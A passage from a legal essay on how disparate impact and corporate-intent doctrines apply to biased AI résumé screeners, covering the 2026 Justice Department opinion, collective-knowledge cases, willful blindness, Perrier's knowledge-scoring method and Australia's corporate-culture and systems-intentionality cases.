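Lawyers disagree about what disparate impact liability is for. Bains argues that it removes unjustified barriers, which is the view closest to Burger's language. On this view, Duke Power's tests were wrong because they kept out people who could have done the work, whatever the company's motives. The other view is that the doctrine exposes hidden intent. Justice Antonin Scalia suggested in 2009 that it might be constitutional as "an evidentiary tool" used to "smoke out" deliberate discrimination. An employer that insists on a useless test that excludes Black applicants may well have a motive it isn't admitting, which few plaintiffs could prove directly.

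For human decision-makers, the two accounts often lead to the same result. They can differ when a learned model creates a barrier that nobody intended, because if the doctrine exists only to expose intent, there is none to expose. Bains thinks laws against intentional discrimination are inadequate for AI because most developers do not set out to discriminate.

*Griggs* fits the hidden-intent account poorly, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Duke Power's history of rigidly segregating jobs by race gives reason to suspect the company despite that finding, but Burger did not rest his decision on that suspicion. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court gave both sides something to cite. It extended disparate impact to housing and noted that the doctrine can help uncover intent, but it warned that liability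 for a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The Trump administration first rejected the doctrine outright. In April 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), in which he declared disparate impact liability "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. He also described the doctrine as creating a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That description is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which generally lets an employer keep a practice if it has good business reasons for it. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases within about a month and cut off funding to state agencies that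 brought similar claims.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that they were not in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions based on race, and that the government may not pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do. The office accepted disparate impact only as a way of finding practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

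The office made three corrections to the EEOC's approach. First, an employer would establish business necessity by showing that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related. Second, a plaintiff would have to show, starting with her complaint, that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. Third, she would need specific evidence of an available alternative that causes less disparity and is equally effective, taking into account its cost and other burdens.

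Together these changes would probably defeat the claim against the employer in the résumé screener case. Training selects whatever predicts the target, so almost any working model is at least a rational way of choosing people. The variant is slightly less accurate, and the office would side with the employer wherever cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The employer could also blame the disparity on an outside factor, namely that more women take career breaks. That argument seems weak, because it would have worked for Duke Power too. The company's tests turned unequal schooling into unequal access to jobs, although it had not run North Carolina's schools.

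The opinion leaves much of the law in place. Epstein Becker Green notes that it binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the statute. No court had considered the office's reading when the firm published its account. Employees can still bring disparate impact claims in federal court, and state agencies can enforce state laws. Illinois and Maryland have passed bills that put disparate impact into their own statutes, while Texas has an AI law that requires intent. The office excluded age discrimination because the Constitution does not give age the special protection it gives race, so the opinion does not cover Mobley's age claim against Workday.

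The EEOC is moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported the plan in July, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescission would end the four-fifths guideline's official status, but the three steps would remain because they are in the statute.

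### A significant likelihood when nobody meant it

If a court adopted the office's standard, it would have to decide what a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination means for a model that nobody designed to discriminate. Literally, the phrase means the chance that someone acted with the purpose *Feeney* requires. Nobody had that purpose when the trainer set the employment-gap penalty at −0.3. But *Feeney* also covers a decision-maker who reaffirms a policy because of its effects, so someone could have had that purpose when later deciding to keep the model.

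The Office of Legal Counsel also looks for evidence of intent in an employer's refusal of an alternative. It argues that only the refusal of an equally effective alternative permits a strong inference of discrimination. If an alternative has no downside, the employer probably had some reason for rejecting it, and the disparity may be that reason. The Supreme Court had already treated such an alternative as evidence that an employer's test was a pretext in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975).

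The strength of the inference depends on how often people refuse good alternatives for dull reasons. Imagine that 2 in 100 product managers want fewer women to pass, and that all of them would shelve the variant. Suppose half of the other 98 would also shelve it, perhaps to meet a release date. The chance that a manager who shelved it wanted fewer women is then

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04.

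If only one in twenty of the others would shelve it, the chance rises to

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

The figures are invented, but the difference between them matters. Developers usually train many candidate models and release one, so innocent refusals to switch are probably common, and an unreleased variant is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is much stronger if someone showed the manager both sets of pass rates, proposed the switch, and got no sensible answer.

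A court could also read the standard objectively. The office borrowed much of its reasoning from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when circumstances create a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The office thinks this avoids the difficulty of proving anyone's actual state of mind. In hiring, a useless model feature and a free alternative could then be enough for liability even if nobody had a bad motive. This reading would be quite close to the barrier account in the plainest cases. The two would still differ over a moderately useful model with a slightly less accurate alternative, which is probably the situation in most real disputes about screening models.

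On either reading, an employer that never asks its vendor about alternatives has not refused one, so it would be safer from liability than an employer that asks, learns of a better model and hesitates. The duty to search that Black and colleagues propose would remove that advantage, but the office puts the whole burden of finding an alternative on the plaintiff.

### Whether models suit the doctrine

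Well before the administration turned against disparate impact, scholars doubted that the doctrine could handle learned models. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, describes how biased training data and proxies produce discriminatory results, and argues that the business necessity defense is the main obstacle to liability. Because a model is built to find correlations with its target, an employer can easily show that it predicts something, even if the correlation comes from past prejudice. Pauline Kim's *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) calls the doctrine "a poor fit" for data-driven decisions because its elements do not map neatly onto them.

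Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that this is backwards. (This Kim is Yunsieg Kim, not Pauline Kim.) A hiring manager may judge the same résumé differently before and after lunch, while a model applies the same criteria every time, which makes its statistics cleaner. Investigators can also rerun a model with altered inputs, or replace it with a different version and measure the change, which they cannot do with a manager's judgment. Kim and Eisler call a model "flat", meaning that it is one process rather than a mixture of moods, loyalties and office culture that a court must disentangle. It doesn't matter that nobody can see inside the model, because the first step concerns inputs and outputs. They add that human judgment is also a black box, and that courts developed the doctrine to deal with it.

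Kim and Eisler's argument is convincing about the first step and about testing alternatives, if someone has kept the model's old version and settings. Barocas and Selbst have the better argument on business necessity. Kim and Eisler expect an opaque model to make the employer's burden heavier, because the employer would have to explain why those particular features and weights are necessary. But an employer might avoid that explanation by showing that people with high scores later did well at work. It would need to show even less under the Justice Department's reading, which requires only a rational connection. The doctrine may therefore make a model's disparity easy both to prove and to justify.

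Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on missing information rather than inadequate law. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers with made-up profiles sue, as courts have allowed in housing since 1982. They would also require employers to report outcomes by group and give regulators a right to audit the totals. They model the reporting rule on the EEO-1, an annual report on the makeup of a company's workforce. But in July 2026 the administration moved to end that 60-year-old requirement, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026).

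Informational and legal obstacles are also harder to separate than Kim and Eisler suggest. Legal privilege, for example, keeps Workday's bias tests from Mobley. Kim and Eisler treat obstacles such as trade secrecy and limits on who may sue as secondary. They may be right about the many people who never suspect a model was involved. But the woman with the employment gap already suspects one, so her main obstacles are legal. She needs the pass rates to make a strong claim, and she probably can't get them without suing.

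### When the employer corrects the disparity

An employer that finds a disparity takes a risk by correcting it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white firefighters in New Haven had passed the city's promotion exams at a much higher rate than Black firefighters. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. A group of mostly white firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The majority held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could justify it only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

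The pass rates fell well short of four-fifths, but they did not give the city that basis. The city also needed good grounds to believe that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact, and it had no good grounds to believe either.

If the employer learned of the 0.67 ratio, obtained the variant and rescored everyone, at least ten men who had passed would fail. They could argue, as the New Haven firefighters did, that the employer took away their result because of their sex. The 0.67 ratio alone would not be a sufficient defense, and the variant would help only if the employer could show that it was as good as the old model or that the old model was not job-related. The Justice Department's opinion cites a 2011 appeals court decision that applied *Ricci*'s logic to sex.

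Adopting the variant before the next vacancy opens would be safer. The majority in *Ricci* left employers free to consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to every group. At that stage nobody has passed or failed, so nobody loses a result. The employer could not instead keep the model and lower the threshold only for women, because the 1991 Act forbids different cutoff scores by sex.

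The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It wrote mainly about race, but if the same reasoning applies to sex, choosing the variant because it passes more women would be suspect even before the next vacancy. The office also counts refusing an equally good variant as evidence of discriminatory intent, so an employer could be accused of such intent whether it adopts the variant or refuses it.

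A developer can avoid this problem by switching for a different reason. Someone who drops the employment-gap feature because it reproduces prejudiced ratings and does little to predict future work is correcting an error. She may know that more women will pass, but under *Feeney* that effect need not be her reason for acting. A court would have to take her word for it or look for her reasons in the company's messages and meeting notes. Kim and Eisler acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that a model designed around neutral goals might survive constitutional scrutiny, though they don't describe one.

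The employer faces this choice only once someone there knows about both the disparity and the alternative, and in the résumé screener case nobody does.

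## Adding together what different employees knew

In the résumé screener case, two people at the vendor and one at the employer each know part of what happened. The usual rule for attributing a state of mind to an organization, respondeat superior, holds it responsible for the acts and mental states of an employee who acts within the job and at least partly for the organization's benefit. The rule does not combine what different employees knew. American courts adopted it around the time of the Civil War to make companies pay for their employees' civil wrongs, and the Supreme Court approved it for a crime requiring knowledge or intent in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909).

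*Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) argues that the rule worked well enough when a few people ran each company, because a court could ask what those people had intended. In large companies, the rule is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient. A lobbyist for Sun-Diamond Growers defrauded his own employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. An appeals court upheld the charges against the company because he might also have meant to help it, although the judges thought the company looked more like a victim. In an English case, a ferry sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. Its operator was sloppy at every level, but no single employee had been grossly negligent, and the court found the company not guilty of manslaughter.

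A single employee who knew all the relevant facts about the screener would be enough for respondeat superior, even if that employee was junior. No employee knew them all, so a plaintiff would need a court to combine what several people knew.

### Mr. McDonough's withdrawals

The leading case for adding together what different employees knew is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury within fifteen days. A bank that willfully failed to report committed a felony if the failure was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year.

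James McDonough was a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he wrote two to four checks to cash, each for less than $10,000, and presented them together to one teller, who handed him a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. Only the bank was convicted, on 31 counts.

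The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of the job, and also the sum of what all its employees knew. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". She said the jury could find willfulness if either an employee had willfully failed to file or the bank as an institution had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. The jury could judge that indifference from the bank's training, its compliance checks and how it carried out its policies.

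On appeal the bank argued that this would convict a company merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that large companies divide up their work and the knowledge that goes with it, so a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all of that knowledge.

The prosecution may not have needed the collective knowledge theory. A former teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff guessed that he was a bookmaker. Every teller who paid McDonough saw the full amount, so only knowledge of the reporting rule remained to be added up, and the bank had sent a memo about that rule to all its branch managers and head tellers. But the jury acquitted Murphy of helping the bank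 break the law, so it may have relied on the employees' combined knowledge or on the bank's indifference, and the verdict doesn't show which. The court endorsed the theory in broad terms, but in a case where at least one employee probably knew enough by herself.

### Scraps of innocent knowledge

The government relied on this precedent in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) and lost on appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company, known as SAIC, to advise it on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts of interest while working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly submitting false claims for payment. The trial judge told the jury to treat what SAIC's employees knew as "one collective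 pool of information", and the verdict cost SAIC about $6.5 million.

The appeals court ordered a new trial because the instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if nobody there was aware of both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court quoted an earlier decision that had criticized plaintiffs for piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". It also held that the Act already provides a remedy against companies that keep information in separate compartments. A plaintiff can win by showing that a company's structure kept it from learning the truth and that this amounted to deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, both of which the Act counts as acting "knowingly".

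The D.C. Circuit also distinguished the Boston case because, it said, the intent there came from specific employees. That is a generous reading, since the jury could have convicted the bank for institutional indifference alone. The court's point about compartments is more persuasive, but it depends on the wording of the False Claims Act. If a statute uses only the word "knowingly", a court that refuses to combine employees' knowledge has fewer ways to hold liable a company that keeps its employees uninformed.

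### Securities fraud

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud must prove scienter, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked at the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it, rather than at the collective knowledge of all the company's officers and employees.

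This rule has an obvious gap. If a chief executive knows the truth but keeps quiet while the public relations department issues a false statement it believes, neither has lied.

The Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008) is often contrasted with *Southland* because it lets investors proceed without naming the guilty official. Tellabs, which made equipment for telephone networks, had told investors that demand for its two main products was strong. According to the complaint, it was sending customers large numbers of units of the older product that they had not ordered, and it had not shipped a single unit of the newer one. Judge Richard Posner found it very hard to believe that no senior manager involved in the statements knew they were false. He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Nobody would need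 to identify the liar, because someone who knew the announcement was false must have approved it.

The two courts are closer than this suggests. In Posner's example, the court infers that some individual knew, although the plaintiff can't say which one. Posner also quoted the *Southland* test with approval, and he rejected simply adding together what different employees knew. If a clerk accidentally overstates earnings and careless executives repeat the figure, the company has made a false statement but hasn't committed fraud, because nobody meant to deceive.

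Later courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit allowed it only in "exceedingly rare instances" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions*, 2020). The investors pointed to employees who had testified in a separate California lawsuit, but lost because they had shown no "connective tissue" between those employees and the company's statements (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cahill Gordon Discusses Second Circuit Decision on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud*, 2020). In a recent case described by the law firm Goodwin (2026), the court went further and held that a company has scienter only when "a single corporate official" has it.

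### Why purposes do not add up

Knowledge can be added together because it consists of facts, which can be combined to reach new conclusions. Someone who learns the pass rates of both the screener and the shelved variant can work out how much keeping the screener disadvantages women. Logicians use the term "distributed knowledge" for what a group could deduce if its members shared everything they knew.

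A purpose is a reason for acting, and it cannot be deduced by combining what different employees knew. If the data scientist, the analyst and the product manager each have no wish to see fewer women hired, adding together their states of mind does not produce that wish. The Fifth Circuit collected several decisions that make this distinction. In one, a New York federal court accepted that a company may be charged with the collective knowledge of its employees, but held that it can have a culpable state of mind only if a single person has it. A Pennsylvania court wrote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly".

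A group can still have a purpose. Posner compared a company to a panel of judges, who have no single mind but share an intent when they agree on how to decide a case. If five managers agree to keep women out, the group has that purpose because each manager has it.

Pooled knowledge is also poor evidence of purpose. *Feeney* allowed an inference of purpose from foreseeable effects, which makes sense when a person foresaw the effect and went ahead. But facts that nobody had put together cannot have influenced anyone's choice. So even if a court attributed all three facts to the employer, the woman with the employment gap would be no closer to proving disparate treatment.

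Adding together what employees knew could matter under a law that requires only knowledge. Suppose the employer is a federal contractor and certifies to the government that its hiring complies with discrimination law. If the certification is false, liability under the False Claims Act depends on whether the employer knew that, or was reckless or deliberately ignorant about it, and not on anyone's motive for keeping the screener.

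### Knowledge in two companies

Even under the First Circuit's approach, this employer knew only the pass rates, because the HR analyst is the only one of these people who works there. The vendor's employees knew the other two facts. To combine all three, a court would have to attribute one company's knowledge to the other.

Agency law sometimes combines what different parties know. It generally charges a principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts, with what the agent knows about matters within the agent's task. Judge Lin's ruling that a vendor like Workday can be its customers' agent might therefore help attribute the vendor's knowledge to those customers. But she was deciding whether Workday could be sued, and a court would have to go further to attribute Workday's knowledge to its customers.

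If a court took that step, what the data scientist knew would be easier to attribute to the employer, because the employer delegated the screening of its applicants and how the model scores them is part of that task. Attributing the product manager's knowledge of the shelved variant is more doubtful, because the manager dealt with it while running a product for many clients and may never have thought about this employer. Agency law also generally doesn't attribute information to a principal if the agent owes someone else a duty to keep it secret, which could matter if the vendor had tested the variant on another client's confidential data.

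A principal is also not always responsible for an agent who works against it. In the Seventh Circuit opinion, Posner described an employee who hides his embezzlement and so causes his company to overstate its assets. The company has not committed fraud, because he was not trying to further its goals. The comparison to a vendor that conceals a better model from its customers is weak, because the vendor is still doing the job its customers pay for, though less well than it could, whereas the embezzler was stealing from his employer.

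Agency law offers little help in the other direction. An agent is not charged with what its principal knows merely because of their relationship, so the law does not automatically attribute the analyst's knowledge of the pass rates to the vendor. The vendor has to learn the rates, perhaps from a report or a complaint.

Fraud claims are even harder to establish. Suppose the employer's HR director tells applicants that the screening is fair, and believes it. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, the person who makes the false statement or causes it to be made must have the required state of mind, so the vendor's knowledge would not turn the director's honest mistake into a lie. The employer might still be liable under ordinary agency rules if the vendor itself made the statement on the employer's behalf, knowing it was false.

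### Willful blindness

A company that suspects the truth and avoids confirming it may be treated as knowing it. The Supreme Court set out the modern test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one of SEB's fryers, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents. It did not tell him the design was a copy, and he found no infringement.

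The Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The second condition makes the test stricter than the *Model Penal Code*'s, under which awareness of a high probability is usually enough. The company met both conditions when it hid the design's origin from the lawyer, as it had little other reason to keep quiet.

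The analyst in the screener case has seen a gap in pass rates. If she wonders about it but does nothing, she is at most careless. If she believes the model is probably marking women down for career breaks, drafts a question to the vendor and then deletes it so that the answer won't exist in writing, she probably satisfies both conditions. Her employer would then have her knowledge through respondeat superior, without combining it with what other employees knew. Choosing not to run a bias test raises a similar question, and the answer depends largely on the records surrounding the choice.

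Some scholars think willful blindness explains the Bank of New England case too. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that courts should add up employees' knowledge only when the company has been willfully blind. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, objects that this becomes contradictory when no particular person was blind. The company would have known exactly what it was doing wrong, because its employees' knowledge is added together, and yet have avoided finding out, because it was willfully blind.

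### When the controls have decayed

Elliott proposes a different limit, taken from management cybernetics, the study of how organizations regulate themselves. Stafford Beer, who founded the field, distinguished the part of an organization that does the work from the part that regulates it. The regulating part cannot take in everything, so it discards most information. A thermostat, for example, reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold", which is enough to run a heater. The problem arises when a company's controls discard information that the law requires it to use.

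Under this proposal, a judge would tell the jury to add up employees' knowledge only when the company's controls had become too crude for its legal duties. Their combined knowledge would then show that the company had the information it needed but had not built a system capable of using it. In Elliott's example, a tax preparer files a return containing a false figure while the only colleague who knows it is false is out sick. The firm would avoid the instruction if it could show that the failure departed from its policies and its usual way of applying them. For general crimes such as fraud, where no regulation specifies what the controls should catch, courts could compare the company with others in its industry and ask how easily it could have fixed the problem.

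Elliott's proposal fits some duties well. The precedents behind the Boston decision came largely from trucking, another industry with detailed regulations, and it is reasonable to expect a company to collect facts that a regulation tells it to report. But the proposal fits its own leading example less well than Elliott suggests. He describes a customer who used different tellers, none of whom saw the total, at a bank whose rules caught only single large transactions. According to the First Circuit, McDonough used one teller at a time, and the bank's manual told staff to combine transactions they knew added up to $10,000 or more. The problem was that staff ignored adequate written rules. Elliott's test could still apply to the bank, since it covers practice as well as policy.

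For the screener, it is hard to say what the controls must catch. It seems fair to apply the test to an employer that records pass rates by sex but never sends them to anyone who could act on them. But no settled federal rule requires the employer to look for a less discriminatory model, so failing to find the variant would not show that its controls were legally inadequate. The test also replaces the question of what someone knew with the question of how well the company was run, which is close to negligence. The D.C. Circuit objected to collective knowledge partly for that reason.

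### Scoring what a company knows

Many companies now let employees use a language model to query company emails, reports and logs. The system may be able to combine in seconds facts that no employee has put together. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, therefore argues that a company's knowledge should include what its systems can find quickly and reliably. He draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's philosophical theory that a notebook or a phone can function as part of its owner's mind.

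The method begins with a proposition, such as "our hiring tool favours men", and a "pipeline", meaning a particular way of checking it. A typical pipeline searches the company's documents, has a language model write an answer from what the search returns, and then verifies the answer. Each stage can go wrong, and if the errors are independent, the total error is

1 − (1 − search error) × (1 − writing error) × (1 − verification error).

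With errors of 5%, 4% and 2%, that comes to about 10.6%. Perrier then turns the time taken into a speed factor,

1 ÷ (1 + time ÷ reference time),

where the reference time is a yardstick that somebody has to choose. With a yardstick of ten seconds, a two-second answer has a speed factor of about 0.83. The pipeline's score is the speed factor multiplied by one minus the total error, here 0.83 × 0.894, or about 0.74. The company's score for the proposition is that of its best available pipeline, and the company "knows" the proposition if the score reaches a threshold set for the legal context.

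Perrier maps the scores onto familiar legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a pipeline that scores high enough, and constructive knowledge (it ought to have known) if it could have run one but didn't. Refusing to run a reliable check that takes few resources is evidence of willful blindness, and relying on a pipeline the company knows is bad is recklessness.

He tested the method on two imaginary companies with the same 62 invented documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company had a slow keyword search, and the other had a search by meaning with GPT-4 checking the results. The second company scored 0.83 on all four test questions, above the 0.7 threshold for knowledge. The keyword search missed the relevant documents on two questions, and the first company scored zero on those. On the other two, the keyword search found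 everything without error in about six seconds, but the company scored only 0.62 and 0.63, so the method counted it as not knowing what its search had correctly found.

That result comes from the yardstick, which Perrier's figures imply was ten seconds. At that setting, even a perfect search scores below 0.7 if it takes more than about 4.3 seconds. A company that spent a month on a flawless audit and had the report would score about 0.000004. With a yardstick of one day, the six-second search would score above 0.999. Speed is relevant to whether a company should have checked something, but not to whether it knows an answer it already has. The simulation also doesn't show that the modern system really was faster, because it is what Perrier calls a toy model, and he assigned the running times himself.

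The score also has no term for the answer itself. In one of Perrier's examples, a medical device maker's monitoring finds a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted rate. He says the resulting low score means the safety claim is false. But fast and reliable monitoring should score high whatever it finds, and a low score ought to mean that the company can't tell whether the claim is true.

A more practical problem is that a company can avoid counting as having knowledge by testing less. To be cautious, Perrier adds a margin to a pipeline's measured error, and the margin shrinks as the company tests more cases. Suppose two companies have instant pipelines that were wrong in 10% of tests. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 12 percentage points for a company that ran 100 tests and about 3 points for one that ran 2,000, so their scores are roughly 0.78 and 0.87. With a threshold of 0.8, only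 the company that tested more has knowledge. Perrier would call a company reckless if it deployed an important system with no testing at all, which reduces the advantage of testing less but doesn't remove it.

The method gives a mixed but sensible answer for the résumé screener. Perrier argues that a company that never runs a simple four-fifths check on its biased hiring tool has constructive knowledge of the bias. The employer here could run that check in seconds, so it would score close to 1 on whether a disparity exists. It would score close to 0 on whether a better model exists, because the records of the variant are on the vendor's computers. The vendor would score high on both the cause of the disparity and the existence of a better model if its own system could find the data scientist's notes and the product manager's test results together. A court could use such scores to decide what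 each company should have found out, but not why the product manager shelved the variant.

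## Reading intent from policies, culture and systems

Some philosophers and lawyers think a company can have a purpose that none of its employees had, because its way of making decisions gives it reasons that belong to no particular person. Neither Perrier's scores nor the older rules can be used to attribute such a purpose, because the scores measure what a company could find out and the rules depend on what its employees knew.

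The philosopher Peter French made the best-known case for reading intent from a company's policies and procedures in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure. It includes a chart of who holds which post and who answers to whom, and it sets rules for recognizing a decision as the company's own. The decision must come through the right procedure, such as a board vote, and fit the company's basic policies. When people act within this structure, their separate acts become an act of the company, done for the company's reasons. French's example was Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. A director bribed to vote for the cartel would have his own reason, and would deserve blame for it, but Gulf's reason would still be that the cartel served its business aims.

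Under French's rules, a decision must fit company policy to count as the company's. An employer with a written policy against discrimination could therefore never discriminate, and nearly every large employer has one. The law professor Pamela Bucy avoided this problem in *Corporate Ethos* (1991) by looking at what a company encourages in practice. She proposed holding a company criminally liable only if its "ethos" encouraged its agents to commit the crime. A prosecutor could point to sales targets that nobody could meet lawfully, bonuses for the people who met them, directors who did not supervise, or a record of ignoring earlier offences. Sun-Diamond Growers, whose lobbyist was defrauding it, would probably not have been liable under this test. American courts have not adopted it as a rule of liability, though prosecutors and sentencing judges do weigh a company's efforts to obey the law.

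### Australia's corporate culture law

Australia went further in its Criminal Code Act 1995, which drew on the work of French, Bucy and the Australian lawyer Brent Fisse. If a federal offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, section 12.3 lets prosecutors attribute that state of mind to a company by showing that the company authorized or permitted the offence, even tacitly. They can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that a corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice", and it need exist only in the part of the company where the relevant activity takes place, such as a recruitment department.

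Prosecutors have hardly used the culture provisions. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, found no case in which a court had decided for or against a company on them. One prosecution reached trial, but the court dismissed it before the jury could consider it, partly because the offence required dishonesty, which section 12.3 does not mention. Prosecutors do not know what evidence would prove a culture, or how to infer a particular state of mind from one, since a company may tolerate rule-breaking in general without knowing about the offence in question.

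The provisions have had more effect outside criminal trials. Australian judges consider a company's culture of compliance when they set civil penalties, and regulators consider it when they decide who may hold a licence.

### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022), tries to supply the missing link between culture and specific mental states. She observes that people use outside aids, such as recipes and notes, to carry out their plans. A company must rely on such aids because it has no memory of its own and its staff constantly changes. She calls these aids systems of conduct, meaning coordinated steps towards some end. Practices are habits that have become systems, and policies are systems at a more general level. She argues that the systems a company actually runs reveal its state of mind, regardless of what is in its handbook.

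In her analysis, a court first identifies the system as staff operate it, using evidence such as training scripts, pay schemes, refund terms and the handling of complaints. Because a system is a plan for doing something, running it shows a general intention to engage in that conduct. The company must also know the broad outline of its system and the features that make it work, just as someone who bakes a cake from a recipe must know that it needs flour and eggs.

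Bant would allow a court to find that a company intended a result if its system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does. The result could still be a mistake, but that becomes harder to believe the more often it happens. A cook who follows a cake recipe and gets pancakes may have slipped up the first few times. If he keeps following the same steps and starts charging for the pancakes, he means to make pancakes. Under the same approach, a company is reckless if it unreasonably carries on despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm that it does nothing to correct.

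This differs from the collective knowledge theory because Bant does not add up what employees know. An employee's knowledge matters only as far as it bears on their part in the system. A fully automated process can also reveal a company's intention.

### Captain Cook College

The main judicial discussion of the idea is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online diplomas, at times for between A$13,000 and A$20,000. The government paid the College directly, and the student owed the government 120% of the fee. Students took on the debt at a "census date" two weeks into each unit, even if they had never opened the course. The College found most of its students through sales agents, who earned a 20% commission when a student passed the census dates. Some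 agents signed up people who did not understand that they were borrowing money, or who lacked the skills or the computer to study online.

The College had two safeguards against this. Staff telephoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent was no longer there, to check that they understood the commitment. Before the census date, staff also withdrew students who did not take part online and could not be reached, so that they left without a debt. But agents complained that enrolment was "convoluted and difficult" and began taking recruits to competitors. The College dropped both safeguards on September 7, 2015, and agents could then start the call themselves and stay for it.

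The College's monthly income from the scheme rose from $326,125 in August to about $18.9 million in December. In the ten months before the change, 806 enrolments passed the first census date, and 27.9% of those students, roughly 225, incurred debts for courses they never logged in to. In the three months or so after it, 6,032 enrolments passed that date, and 86.5% of the students, roughly 5,200, incurred such debts.

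Managers had good reason to expect this. In late 2014 they learned that about 85% of students at a partner campus, which did not withdraw unreachable students, passed the census date without ever logging in. By May 2015 about half of the College's own recruits were leaving before that date, largely because staff withdrew them. In August 2015 the corporate services manager urged the chief executive in writing to keep rigorous checks and to keep withdrawing students whom staff could not contact.

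The Australian consumer regulator sued under a ban on "unconscionable" business conduct that expressly covers systems of conduct. The College argued that it had never intended its agents to misbehave. The High Court dismissed its appeal, but the judges answered that argument in different ways.

Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that the ban does not require any such intention. They accepted that wanting agents to misbehave differs from wanting more students to stay enrolled while knowing that agents often misbehave, but the College had taken advantage of the students either way. Justice Gleeson agreed on this point.

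Justice Gordon wrote, citing Bant, that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems". She inferred from the dismantling of the safeguards that the College had meant to profit from students who should not have enrolled. Justice Steward adopted her reasons for finding the conduct unconscionable. Justice Edelman developed the point furthest, writing that intention covers both the ends someone chooses and the means. A man who flies from London to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. The College did not want unsuitable students for their own sake, but it kept them enrolled as a means of raising revenue. The regulator therefore did not have to prove that any individual had chosen that means.

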